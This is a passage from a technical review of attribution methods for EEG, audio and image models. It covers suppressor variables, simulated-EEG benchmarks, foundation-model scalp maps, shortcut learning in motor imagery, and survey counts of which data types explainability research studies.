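The model's weights of 1 and −1 suggest that the two electrodes matter equally, but the second electrode carries no information about the signal. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to introduce suppressor variables, which are features that are unrelated to the answer but help a model correct another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. A model may still need the patient's age, because normal blood pressure depends on it.

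The table shows the gradient times input scores for the two electrodes when the signal stays at 2 and only the noise changes. Integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value give the same scores with a baseline of zero, because the model is linear.

| Noise | Electrode 1 reads | Electrode 2 reads | Output | Score of electrode 1 | Score of electrode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
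| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −5 | −3 | −5 | 2 | −3 | 5 |

The output is the same each time, but the scores change with the noise. Averaging the scores over the three moments gives 2 for the first electrode and 0 for the second, which matches where the signal is. Averaging their absolute values gives 4 and 3.3, so a scalp map of absolute scores would still highlight the second electrode.

The strength of the noise also determines the weights. If the noise reached the second electrode at half strength, the model would have to compute x₁ − 2x₂, giving the electrode without signal twice the weight of the other. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) similarly concludes that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the noise.

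Haufe and colleagues warned brain researchers about this problem in 2014. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes their remedy for linear models, which replaces each weight with the covariance between its electrode and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the example, the output is s. The first electrode varies with s, but if the noise is independent of the signal, the second doesn't and gets zero. These covariances form an activation pattern, which shows where the signal appears on the scalp, while the weights show how the model extracts it.

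Most attribution methods have the same problem as the weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that the plain gradient of a linear model is its weights, and that LIME is affected too because it fits a linear model. A deletion test doesn't help, because setting the second electrode to zero leaves the noise in place and changes the output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* found that such tests also assigned importance to the suppressor.

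Whether it is a mistake to credit the second electrode depends on the question. The model does use that electrode, so an engineer designing a headset with fewer electrodes needs to know about it. But a neuroscientist who reads the scalp map as a picture of brain activity would look for the signal in the wrong place. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that the opposite can happen in brain scans, where a location that carries information can get a weight of zero if other locations are enough for the model.

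### Twelve methods on simulated brain signals

To obtain a known right answer, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal simulated EEG. They placed signals at chosen points in a detailed model of the head, computed what 62 electrodes would record in one second, and added noise from random places in the brain. They then trained a separate convolutional network for each of three tasks:

- **Timing.** The network distinguished four kinds of brief response. One peaked about 60 milliseconds into the recording, one at 900 and two at 500. The last two differed only in the part of the brain they came from.
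- **Frequency.** Each recording contained a burst of rhythm in one of four bands between 3 and 58 Hz.
- **Location.** The same kinds of signal came from either the left or the right half of the brain.

They repeated this at five noise levels. At −3.5 decibels, the noise has about twice the power of the signal, and at −23 decibels it has about 200 times the power.

| Signal relative to noise | Timing accuracy | Frequency accuracy | Location accuracy |
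|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| −12 dB | 95.4% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| −16 dB | 90.2% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| −19 dB | 84.9% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
| −23 dB | 73.7% | 42.0% | 71.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

For timing and frequency, they measured the share of total attribution that fell on the planted signal. For location, they compared the attributions with the signal's true scalp map, because every electrode picks up at least a little of it. They also ran the two randomization tests, retraining on shuffled labels and replacing the trained weights. The results for seven of the twelve methods were:

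| Method | Timing | Frequency | Location | Randomization tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Best | Good | Passed |
| LRP | Close to best | Close to best | Good | Passed |
| Gradient times input | Close to best | Close to best | Good | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Best, with Score-CAM | Passed |
| Grad-CAM++ | Worst | Among the worst | Good | Failed |
| Plain gradient | Good | Good | Good | Failed |
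| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Among the worst | Failed |

Grad-CAM's timing is poor because it uses the last convolutional layer, where pooling has already shortened the time axis. Stretching the heatmap back to full length blurs a response that lasted a twentieth of a second. Its scalp maps were the most accurate, but they got worse faster than those of other methods as noise increased.

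The frequency test doesn't show whether a method identified the right frequency. The methods scored electrodes and moments, and the correct answer was the time span of the planted burst. A burst lasted about half of the recording, so even with random scores, about half of the total would fall within it. This may explain why most methods did well.

The location test has a different weakness. The true scalp map shows where the signal arrives, but the network may need a different set of electrodes. If it used some electrodes only to cancel noise, a faithful method would highlight them and score worse as a result. This could explain part of Grad-CAM's lead over DeepLIFT.

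The plain gradient gave similar heatmaps after the researchers randomized the labels or the weights. It was the most common method in the EEG studies they reviewed. They conclude that it is neither class-specific nor model-specific. Adebayo and colleagues had found that it passed randomization tests on photographs. One possible reason for the difference is that software often discards the gradient's sign. Suppose randomization changes four scores from (3, −3, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 0, 0). The correlation between the original and changed scores is 0, but the correlation between their absolute values is 1, so a test on absolute values would find no change.

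The three methods that did well on everything are similar to each other. In a network with ReLU units, plain LRP is nearly the same as gradient times input, and DeepLIFT used a baseline of zeros, which makes it similar to both. Their shared success is therefore less convincing than three independent results would be.

### From one simulated network to real ones

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal tested only one network, a generic convolutional network with ReLU units. They chose this type partly because guided backpropagation and DeconvNet require it, and left transformers and recurrent networks to future work. Their simulated recordings also lack many of the disturbances in real EEG and the gradual changes that occur as a person learns or tires.

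Grad-CAM's timing problem follows from its formula, so it should appear in any network that shortens the time axis before the layer Grad-CAM uses. Grad-CAM's good scalp maps will not carry over to the many EEG networks that mix all electrodes in an early layer, because later layers then have no separate values for each electrode. It is less clear whether DeepLIFT's results will carry over, because it did best in one network and its close match with LRP and gradient times input depends on ReLU units, which many transformers lack.

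Researchers have nevertheless applied these results to transformers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) cites the simulation as evidence that LRP and gradient times input pass the standard tests on EEG, then applies versions of both to EEG foundation models. These are large networks, mostly transformers, trained on large amounts of unlabelled EEG and then fine-tuned for a task.

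### Scalp maps from foundation models

Širca and colleagues compared six foundation models with EEGNet, a convolutional network with 3,400 parameters, on ten datasets. One model, BIOT, failed to learn most of the tasks. For most of the others, they computed attributions with AttnLRP, which has rules for attention. AttnLRP was numerically unstable on BrainOmni and NeuroRVQ, so they used gradient times input for those two models.

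The maps often highlighted the regions that neuroscientists would expect. For tasks that involved moving or imagining a movement, the scores were highest near the middle of the head, above the areas that control movement. For responses to pictures, they were highest at the back, above the visual areas. BrainOmni's maps were the most diffuse. The different attribution method could explain this, but NeuroRVQ's maps came from the same method as BrainOmni's and had sharp peaks.

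Širca and colleagues call the maps a plausibility test and say that passing it isn't enough to establish trust. As in the pointing game on photographs, attributions do well if they match what people expect. The researchers also left out the two datasets where a problem was most likely. In these, covering electrodes that should have been irrelevant hurt most models more than covering the relevant ones, which the researchers think is due to eye movements. Scalp maps for those datasets could have shown whether attributions reveal that a model relies on the wrong electrodes.

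Their tests of missing electrodes give more direct evidence, and they also affect how users should apply occlusion to EEG. Each electrode had a 50% chance of being lost. The researchers either filled the lost channels with zeros or removed them from the input, which some of the models allow:

| Model | Accuracy lost with zeros | Accuracy lost with removal |
|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 12.8 points | 2.4 points |
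| NeuroRVQ | 11.9 points | 4.8 points |

Most of BrainOmni's loss therefore came from the zeros, and little from the missing information. An occlusion test that sets an electrode to zero would count both effects as the electrode's contribution. Removing the channel is better where the network allows it, as with image patches in vision transformers.

### What five segments can show

*EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) tests six attribution methods on four transformers and EEGMamba, a state space model. It averages each method's scores over many recordings, masks one electrode or stretch of time at a time, and computes the rank correlation between the scores and the resulting drops in the model's output.

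For electrodes, the results varied widely by model. On recordings that doctors had classified as abnormal, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.98 on CBraMod but only 0.09 on BIOT. Grad-CAM was usually the worst method, and Ma and Wang say this is because transformers lack a proper feature map. The caption lists one normal and one abnormal subject, so these results may describe only two people.

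For time, Ma and Wang used recordings with a type of epileptic discharge. Three of the models divide a recording into only five segments, called patches, so each correlation compares two rankings of five items:

| Method | CBraMod | EEGMamba | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| SHAP | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
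| Occlusion | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Five items can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. If the scores were random, each order would be equally likely, so we can count how often chance would produce a given correlation:

| Rank correlation | Orders that reach it | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 120 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 or more | 5 of 120 | 0.083 |
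| 0.8 or more | 8 of 120 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 or more | 14 of 120 | 0.233 |

Because the ranking has only five entries, even a perfect match has a p-value of 0.017, though the paper reports it as below 0.001. A correlation of −0.9, which the paper marks as significant, has a p-value of 0.083. If the 18 correlations in the results table were independent and all the scores random, there would be a 14% chance of at least one perfect match. More recordings would make the averages more precise but would not add entries to the ranking.

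The four equal correlations for CBraMod are weaker evidence of reliable attributions than they seem. Ma and Wang consider the evidence moderate, but the methods may have ranked the five patches in the same order, which would make the four correlations a single result. The discharges in these recordings are also periodic, so it is possible that no patch mattered much more than the others.

Occlusion's correlation of −0.7 on CBraMod is odd because the test masks one patch at a time, as occlusion does. The two procedures probably filled in the masked patches differently, which was enough to reverse much of the ranking.

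The other two models have more patches, nine for BIOT and 15 for EEGPT. EEGPT's correlation of 0.69 for occlusion is therefore better evidence than the perfect match on EEGMamba. BIOT's results are harder to use because the paper marks a correlation of 0.700 as significant but not one of 0.771, which nine patches can't produce unless some scores are tied.

Ma and Wang also use a large language model to turn the attributions into a report for doctors. The report can make the scores easier to read, but it adds no evidence that they are faithful. If the model's training data covered which brain regions to expect, it might explain a faulty attribution map just as fluently.

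### From electrodes to brain sources

Doctors usually describe EEG in terms of rhythms and brain regions. The preprint *EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) converts attribution scores for electrodes and moments into these terms without changing the network. To get scores for frequencies, it uses the inverse Fourier transform that Vielhaben and colleagues had placed in front of a network. To get scores for brain regions, it replaces the Fourier transform with a model of how activity at each point in the brain reaches each electrode.

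If the activity of source i reaches electrode j with strength Wⱼᵢ, the score of the source is

Aᵢ = zᵢ · Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ · (Aⱼ / xⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activity of the source, xⱼ is the electrode's reading and Aⱼ is the electrode's score.

This formula can give the sources correct scores even when a noise-cancelling channel makes the electrodes' scores misleading. In the first row of the earlier example, the electrodes' readings are 7 and 5 and their scores are 7 and −5, so the ratios Aⱼ/xⱼ are 1 and −1. The brain signal reaches only the first electrode, so its score is 2 × 1 = 2. The noise reaches both electrodes with equal strength, so its score is 5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

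The result depends on a correct model of the head. Suppose the user wrongly assumes that the noise reaches the second electrode at half strength. To explain the readings, the noise would have to be 10 and the signal −3. The formula then gives the signal a score of −3 × 1 = −3 and the noise a score of 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. These scores still sum to the output of 2, so checking conservation doesn't reveal the mistake. Shama and colleagues show that an error in the estimated activity of the sources changes the scores only in proportion to that error, but their calculation assumes the strengths Wⱼᵢ are right.

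Real source estimates are also uncertain because there are far more sources than electrodes. Shama and colleagues estimated the activity of about 5,500 sources from recordings with 19 to 128 electrodes. Countless combinations of sources would produce the same readings, so the software has to add assumptions to arrive at one.

The first test of EEG-PRISM used 400 simulated recordings and five networks, three of them foundation models. The class of each recording depended only on its frequency band. The band with the highest attribution was the correct one in 94% to 100% of cases. The attributions also pointed to the correct one of five brain regions in 60% to 69% of cases, compared with about 20% for guessing.

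We can learn little about the networks from either result. The formula multiplies by the activity of each source or frequency, so the strongest ones tend to get high scores whatever the network does. Location was also unrelated to the class, so the networks had no need to use it. Comparing the attributions with the estimated brain activity alone would show how much they add.

In a test on 124 patients with epilepsy, the networks had learned to recognize seizures but not where they began. EEG-PRISM found the region of onset in about half of the recordings. Always choosing the right posterior region would be correct for 45 of the patients (36%), because their seizures began there. The scores were highest for slow rhythms below 8 Hz, which agrees with the doctors' notes.

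A third analysis compared people with and without autism. The best network classified only 66% of them correctly, and EEGNet only 53%, so even a faithful attribution would show only weak evidence of whether a person has autism.

Shama and colleagues ran LRP only on the two smaller networks because they found no stable software for the transformers. But Širca and colleagues ran AttnLRP on two of the same transformers, LaBraM and CBraMod, and *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) also applies LRP to EEG transformers. Software therefore seems to be part of the obstacle to using LRP on these models.

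### A suspected shortcut in motor imagery

In a motor imagery experiment, an arrow on a screen shows people whether to imagine moving their left or right hand, and a network predicts which hand they imagined from their EEG. The brain responds differently to arrows on the left and right, so the network could learn to recognize the response to the arrow instead of the imagined movement. Such a network would be useless outside the laboratory, where there is no arrow.

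Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (2026), using two public datasets with 85 and 54 people. They trained each model twice, once on recordings that began when the arrow appeared and once on recordings of equal length that began half a second later. The models were DeepConvNet, a convolutional network; REVE, a foundation model; and CSP+LDA, an older method that uses the average strength of rhythms over the whole recording.

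| Model | Effect of including the arrow's appearance, first dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | +12.6 points | +5.4 points |
| REVE | +8.9 points | +5.3 points |
| CSP+LDA, trained on other people | −3.2 points | −3.3 points |
| CSP+LDA, trained on the same person | −0.1 points | −2.6 points |

The attributions suggest where the extra accuracy came from. In the first dataset, DeepConvNet's scores peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared. Two electrodes towards the back of the head, P3 and P4, accounted for 30% of the attribution, compared with the 7% they would have if it were divided evenly among the 27 electrodes. When the recordings began later, the scores were spread over the whole period, and the top electrodes were C3 and C4, above the areas that control hand movements. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave similar results, which matters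 because the plain gradient had failed the randomization tests on simulated EEG.

The raw recordings also support this conclusion. Trocellier and colleagues averaged them and found that the brain's response to the arrow differed between left and right after about 0.2 seconds in the first dataset and 0.1 seconds in the second. The difference was larger in the people whose accuracy had changed most. Together with the change in accuracy, this is strong evidence that the networks used the response to the arrow.

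A scalp map alone would have suggested the wrong remedy, removing electrodes. After the researchers removed P3, P4 and the electrode between them, DeepConvNet's accuracy still rose from 75.1% to 84.3% when the recording included the arrow's appearance. They explain that the response to the arrow spreads to other electrodes, where the network can find it. Only starting the recording later stopped the network from using this response.

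Some details of the attributions reflect the networks more than the brain. REVE's scores had peaks about one second apart, perhaps because it cuts recordings into one-second pieces. Grad-CAM couldn't have produced a scalp map for DeepConvNet, because that network combines the electrodes in its first block, and its last feature maps have 23 positions in time but no electrode dimension.

The comparison with CSP+LDA doesn't show that deep networks are the cause. The researchers removed frequencies below 8 Hz for CSP+LDA but kept them for the networks, and responses to pictures consist largely of slow waves. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the difference. The later recordings may also contain some visual evidence, because in the first dataset the arrow stayed on the screen for 1.25 seconds and a feedback bar then replaced it.

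Širca and colleagues also used the second dataset, and found high attribution scores for NeuroRVQ, LaBraM and EEGNet towards the back of the head as well as in the expected place. If those recordings included the moment when the arrow appeared, the response to it could explain some of these scores. Repeating the analysis with a later start would test this.

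## Why has research concentrated on images, and does it still?

Up to 2020, images, text and tables were the most common types of data in explainability research at the main computer science conferences, and most heatmaps were drawn on images. Surveys include few papers on speech, EEG or other signals, though some of this shortage may be due to the sources they covered. The surveys also cover different publications and years, so their results can't simply be combined.

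### What the counts show

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers from twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. They kept 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and categorized the 312 that introduced one. Images, text and tables were the most common inputs. Most heatmap methods were applied to images, while methods that produce a list of feature scores were applied to every type of data. Three quarters of the papers explained neural networks, and 63% dealt with classification.

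The choice of conferences affects this ranking. Two of the twelve, CVPR and ICCV, specialize in computer vision and one, ACL, in language. The others cover artificial intelligence in general, machine learning, data mining, search and the web. None of the twelve specializes in speech or signal processing, so papers at speech conferences were not counted. The classification scheme has categories for images, video, text and time series, but none for audio.

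The search terms can also miss relevant papers. Nauta and colleagues looked for titles containing words that begin with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". The paper that introduced DeepLIFT, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, appeared at one of the twelve conferences, but its title contains no such word.

In a more direct count for EEG, a 2021 search by Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found explanations in fewer than 0.6% of deep learning papers. This doesn't show that EEG lags behind images, because most deep learning papers on photographs may not explain their models either. If there were 100,000 papers on photographs and 5,000 on EEG, and 0.6% of each included explanations, there would be 600 explanation papers on photographs and only 30 on EEG, although researchers in both fields explained their models equally often. To find out whether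 EEG is neglected, someone would have to run the same search for both types of data.

Medicine gives a different picture. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 and selected 82 studies in which suitable users, such as doctors or patients, evaluated explanations of a working model:

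| Type of data | Studies | Share of the 82 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 35 | 43% |
| Images | 27 | 33% |
| Time series | 12 | 15% |
| Video | 8 | 10% |
| Graphs | 7 | 9% |
| Text | 4 | 5% |
| Audio | 1 | 1% |

(The numbers add up to 94, so some studies must have used more than one type.)

In the healthcare sample, tables were more common than images, and text, one of the top three types at the computer science conferences, was near the bottom. The sample shows which explanations people have evaluated in healthcare, not which ones researchers have developed, because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 84 healthcare papers without a user study at the last stage of selection. A paper that tested heatmaps of X-rays only with deletion tests would have been left out. But they didn't restrict the type of data, so the single audio study is better evidence of a gap than the absence of audio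 from a list of vision and language conferences.

### Did the field inherit its focus from early methods?

CAM, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation came out of work on convolutional image classifiers. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) wrote that most research on such methods had centred on convolutional networks.

Citations show how much of this early work remained influential. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collects 5,199 explainability papers published up to the end of 2022. It sorts them by academic field, not data type, so it doesn't show how many concerned images. It does list the ten computer science papers that explainability papers in that field cited most.

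Eight of the ten are the papers behind LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeconvNet, LRP and DeepLIFT. The four whose titles mention convolutional networks, pixels or visual explanations together received 2.2% of the citations to computer science papers. LIME and SHAP, which don't require images, ranked first and second with 2.4%. Image classifiers therefore strongly influenced the field, but its two most cited methods were general from the start.

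Image research has had less visible influence outside computer science. Jacovi also lists the ten explainability papers from computer science that researchers in other fields cited most, and none of their titles mentions images. Several concern the importance of variables in random forests, which usually work on tables, and one is Haufe and colleagues' 2014 warning to brain researchers. Some of these papers are old and have had more time to be cited, but the list still suggests that the concentration on images is mainly found in one part of computer science.

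An early start with images can't fully explain why research would stay focused on them, because occlusion and integrated gradients also work on waveforms, and EEG researchers have often used the plain gradient. But early methods seem to have shaped researchers' habits, judging by the references in Wall and colleagues' audit of Grad-CAM papers.

### Are images popular because people can check them by eye?

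The three most common data types in Nauta and colleagues' review are images, text and tables, and explanations for all three are easy to read. Anyone can see whether a heatmap highlights the dog in a photograph. Most people can also understand a highlighted word, or a high score for a table column labelled "age", but few can judge a highlighted stretch of an EEG recording. This fits the idea that researchers prefer data they can check by eye, but it fits other explanations equally well, such as there being more models and public datasets for these three types.

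Researchers do rely on looking at examples to judge methods. Nauta and colleagues found that of 312 papers that introduced a method, 33% supported it only with examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included some quantitative test, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 16, involved experts in the subject. Over the years, papers had become less likely to rely on examples alone.

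These percentages describe how researchers evaluated their methods, not why they chose their data. A better test would be to compare how often papers on images and papers on other data rely on examples. If ease of viewing were an important reason for choosing images, one might expect papers on images to rely on examples more often.

Researchers also rarely check whether people understand the explanations. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports on 253 papers with keywords that suggested human involvement. Of the 237 that were on topic, 54% contained a human evaluation, which is about 128 papers, or 0.7% of the whole explainability literature. This figure is probably too low, because it counts every paper that the keyword search missed as having no evaluation. Nauta and colleagues found 22%, but only among papers that introduced a method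 at twelve major conferences.

### A cat in the heatmap

Kindermans and colleagues were concerned that faults could go unnoticed in data that is hard to inspect. They changed how images of handwritten digits are encoded to show how such a fault could arise.

In the first encoding, black is 0 and white is 1. In the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. They then changed the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift. If w is a unit's list of weights, b its constant and m the shift, the new constant is b − w·m, and the unit computes

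w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Everything after this step stays the same. The two networks have the same weights and gradients and give the same answer for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%. (Kindermans and colleagues call the network convolutional, but they describe three fully connected layers of 1,024 units.)

A model with two pixels and weights of 3 and 2 shows what happens to the attributions. The image has one white pixel and one black pixel:

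| | First encoding | Second encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (white, black) | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Constant | 0 | 5 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Plain gradient | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 3, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

Gradient times input gives the white pixel all the credit in the first encoding and none in the second. The experiment with digits showed the same pattern. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each produced the same heatmaps for both networks, while gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different ones. SmoothGrad averages another method's scores, and its heatmaps changed whenever that method's did.

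Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should respond to a change in the input only if the model does, which they call *input invariance*. A milder interpretation is possible for integrated gradients. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so one explanation compares the image with an all-black image and the other with an all-white one. In the example, the output is 3 units above that of the all-black image and 2 units below that of the all-white one. Both explanations are correct if the user knows what zero stands for.

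Finding out what zero stands for is easy with photographs but takes more care with signals. In SPES, for example, zero is the recording's average strength, so a user who took it for silence would misread the attribution scores.

A black baseline doesn't solve the problem in general. Kindermans and colleagues next added a checkerboard pattern to every digit and again adjusted the first layer to cancel it. Integrated gradients failed with the black baseline too, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. Adding the pattern to the baseline would restore the original scores, because the difference between input and baseline would be the same as before, but a user would have to know about the pattern to do this.

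In the last experiment, they chose the shift so that the heatmap would show a hand-drawn cat. Let g be the gradient at a pixel, x the pixel's value and s the score that the drawing requires. The shift is

m = s/g − x

so gradient times input gives g · (x + m) = s. If the gradient is 2, the pixel is 0.5 and the drawing needs a score of 1.2, the shift is 0.1. The new value of 0.6 times the gradient of 2 gives 1.2. Kindermans and colleagues limited each shift to 0.3 in either direction, so the digit remained visible in the image.

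The network still recognized the digit, but the heatmaps showed a cat. This happened with gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with either baseline. Of the attribution methods tested in this experiment, only PatternAttribution was unaffected. Its reference point is set using the covariance between the input and a unit's output, and adding a constant to the input doesn't change that covariance. The remedy by Haufe and colleagues for linear models of brain signals also uses the covariance between input and output.

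Anyone who saw the cat would know that something was wrong. Kindermans and colleagues argue that it is unclear how anyone would notice the same manipulation in a language or audio model. They call this paradoxical, because people most need attributions for data they can't inspect.

The argument is persuasive, but the experiments used only images of digits. A user can check for this fault without visual inspection by adding a constant to the input, adjusting the first layer to cancel it, and comparing the attribution scores before and after. The check works as well on a waveform as on a photograph. It detects sensitivity to the encoding, but it can't show which encoding gives the more useful explanation.

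### Can easy viewing mislead?

Even with images, visual inspection catches only some faults in attribution maps. A cat in the map for a digit is obvious, but the effect of subtracting 1 from every pixel is harder to notice. The subtraction changes white strokes from 1 to 0, so gradient times input gives them a score of zero and assigns scores to the black background instead. The digit can still be visible as an empty shape, which a viewer might take as a sign that the network had recognized it.

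Clear pictures have misled people in other experiments. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Selvaraju and colleagues showed people guided backpropagation pictures of scenes with two kinds of object, and they could not tell which object the picture was meant to explain. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, relevance scores that wrongly summed to zero still produced convincing heatmaps.

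An odd-looking heatmap is ambiguous too. If the scores fall on the grass next to a cow, the attribution method may have failed, or the network may have used the grass. Nauta and colleagues point out that people can't tell which happened by looking at the picture. They also report a concern that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that better reflect the network.

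Researchers may therefore have favored images because the results are easy to view, even though this may not make them more reliable. Looking at the results lets researchers catch gross errors, but also makes it tempting to check no further. It is just as tempting to stop checking when a scalp map matches the expected brain region.

### Boxes, planted evidence and spectrograms

Many image collections come with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around objects, so researchers can compute localization scores without collecting new data. These scores measure one form of *coherence*, the agreement between an explanation and what people already know or believe. Coherence was one of the two properties that papers measured most often in Nauta and colleagues' review.

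This could help explain the lack of work on EEG, where even experts often can't mark the evidence. It explains less about audio, because some sound collections give the start and end of each event, as in the benchmark by Bolaños and colleagues.

Images also make it easy to add a known feature and test whether an explanation finds it. A researcher can paint a blue dot on a photograph and know exactly which pixels it covers. Nauta and colleagues describe a set of artificial flower pictures in which only the colour distinguishes the classes, so a correct explanation must highlight the coloured area. Researchers have also run such experiments on other data, adding words to texts, coughs to emotional speech and rhythms to simulated EEG.

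The correct answer is known more precisely for some types of data than for others. When a researcher places a dot in an image, its exact position is known. A cough in a recording overlaps with other sounds, but its timing is still known. For a simulated brain signal, even the true scalp map may be the wrong answer, because the network may use some electrodes only to cancel noise.

Tests of explanations on artificial data with a known answer probably had little influence on researchers' choice of data, because few papers used them. In a set of 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues list 18 that used such tests and 31 that removed or added features step by step.

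Spectrograms may have had a larger effect on audio research. A spectrogram is a grid of numbers, so a convolutional network can process it like an image, and Grad-CAM and similar methods run without changes. Buck and colleagues explained machine sounds in this way. Audio researchers may therefore have felt less need to develop their own methods, though no count of papers tests this. Borrowing could explain why audio methods resemble image methods, but not why there are few audio papers, because it doesn't reduce the amount of work on audio.

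Attribution methods borrowed from image research don't work perfectly on audio, because sounds overlap in a spectrogram. Researchers have developed some methods specifically for audio, such as audioLIME and Listen to Interpret.

### Has research moved to language models?

Language was already prominent in a review of newer networks. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) covers 55 papers on explaining attention-based models that combine several types of data, receive several inputs or generate content. Most of the papers dealt with models that handle either images and text together or language alone. The explanations most often came from attention weights and related techniques.

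The search terms included "audio", "speech" and "signal" as well as "image" and "text", so the lack of work on sound isn't due to missing search terms. But the search also required the word "transformer", which favours language in a sample that starts in 2020, because transformers began in machine translation and spread to other data later. Kibria and colleagues add that explanations were mostly tested unsystematically, with little attention to differences between types of data.

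Their sample ends in January 2024, and the others end earlier or only a few months later, so none of them can show how research was divided in 2025 and 2026. Work on images continued, and Wall and colleagues' audit alone covers 175 papers from 2021 onward. But without a matching count for language models, we can't tell from this whether there is now more research on images or on language models.

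Anyone making a new count would also have to separate attribution from the study of a model's internal mechanisms. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". An attribution method scores the words in the input and might give "keys" the highest score. A researcher studying mechanisms would investigate how information about the plural gets from "keys" to the prediction of the verb, perhaps by switching off one attention head at a time and checking whether the verb changes.

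Research on attribution and research on mechanisms can overlap. Arora and colleagues score the internal parts of language models much as other methods score words. But most questions about mechanisms don't require a score for each input feature. So even if explainability research as a whole moved to language models, the number of papers on attribution for text could stay the same or fall.

Some of the work on language models also applies to signals. Speech recognizers and EEG foundation models are now often transformers, so researchers can use the same rules for tracing relevance through attention, as Širca and colleagues did with AttnLRP.

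The choice of units doesn't carry over as easily. Text is already divided into words that people can read, but someone has to divide a recording. Dividing recordings into words helped Shen and colleagues with spoken commands, but it didn't solve the problem for speaker recognition.
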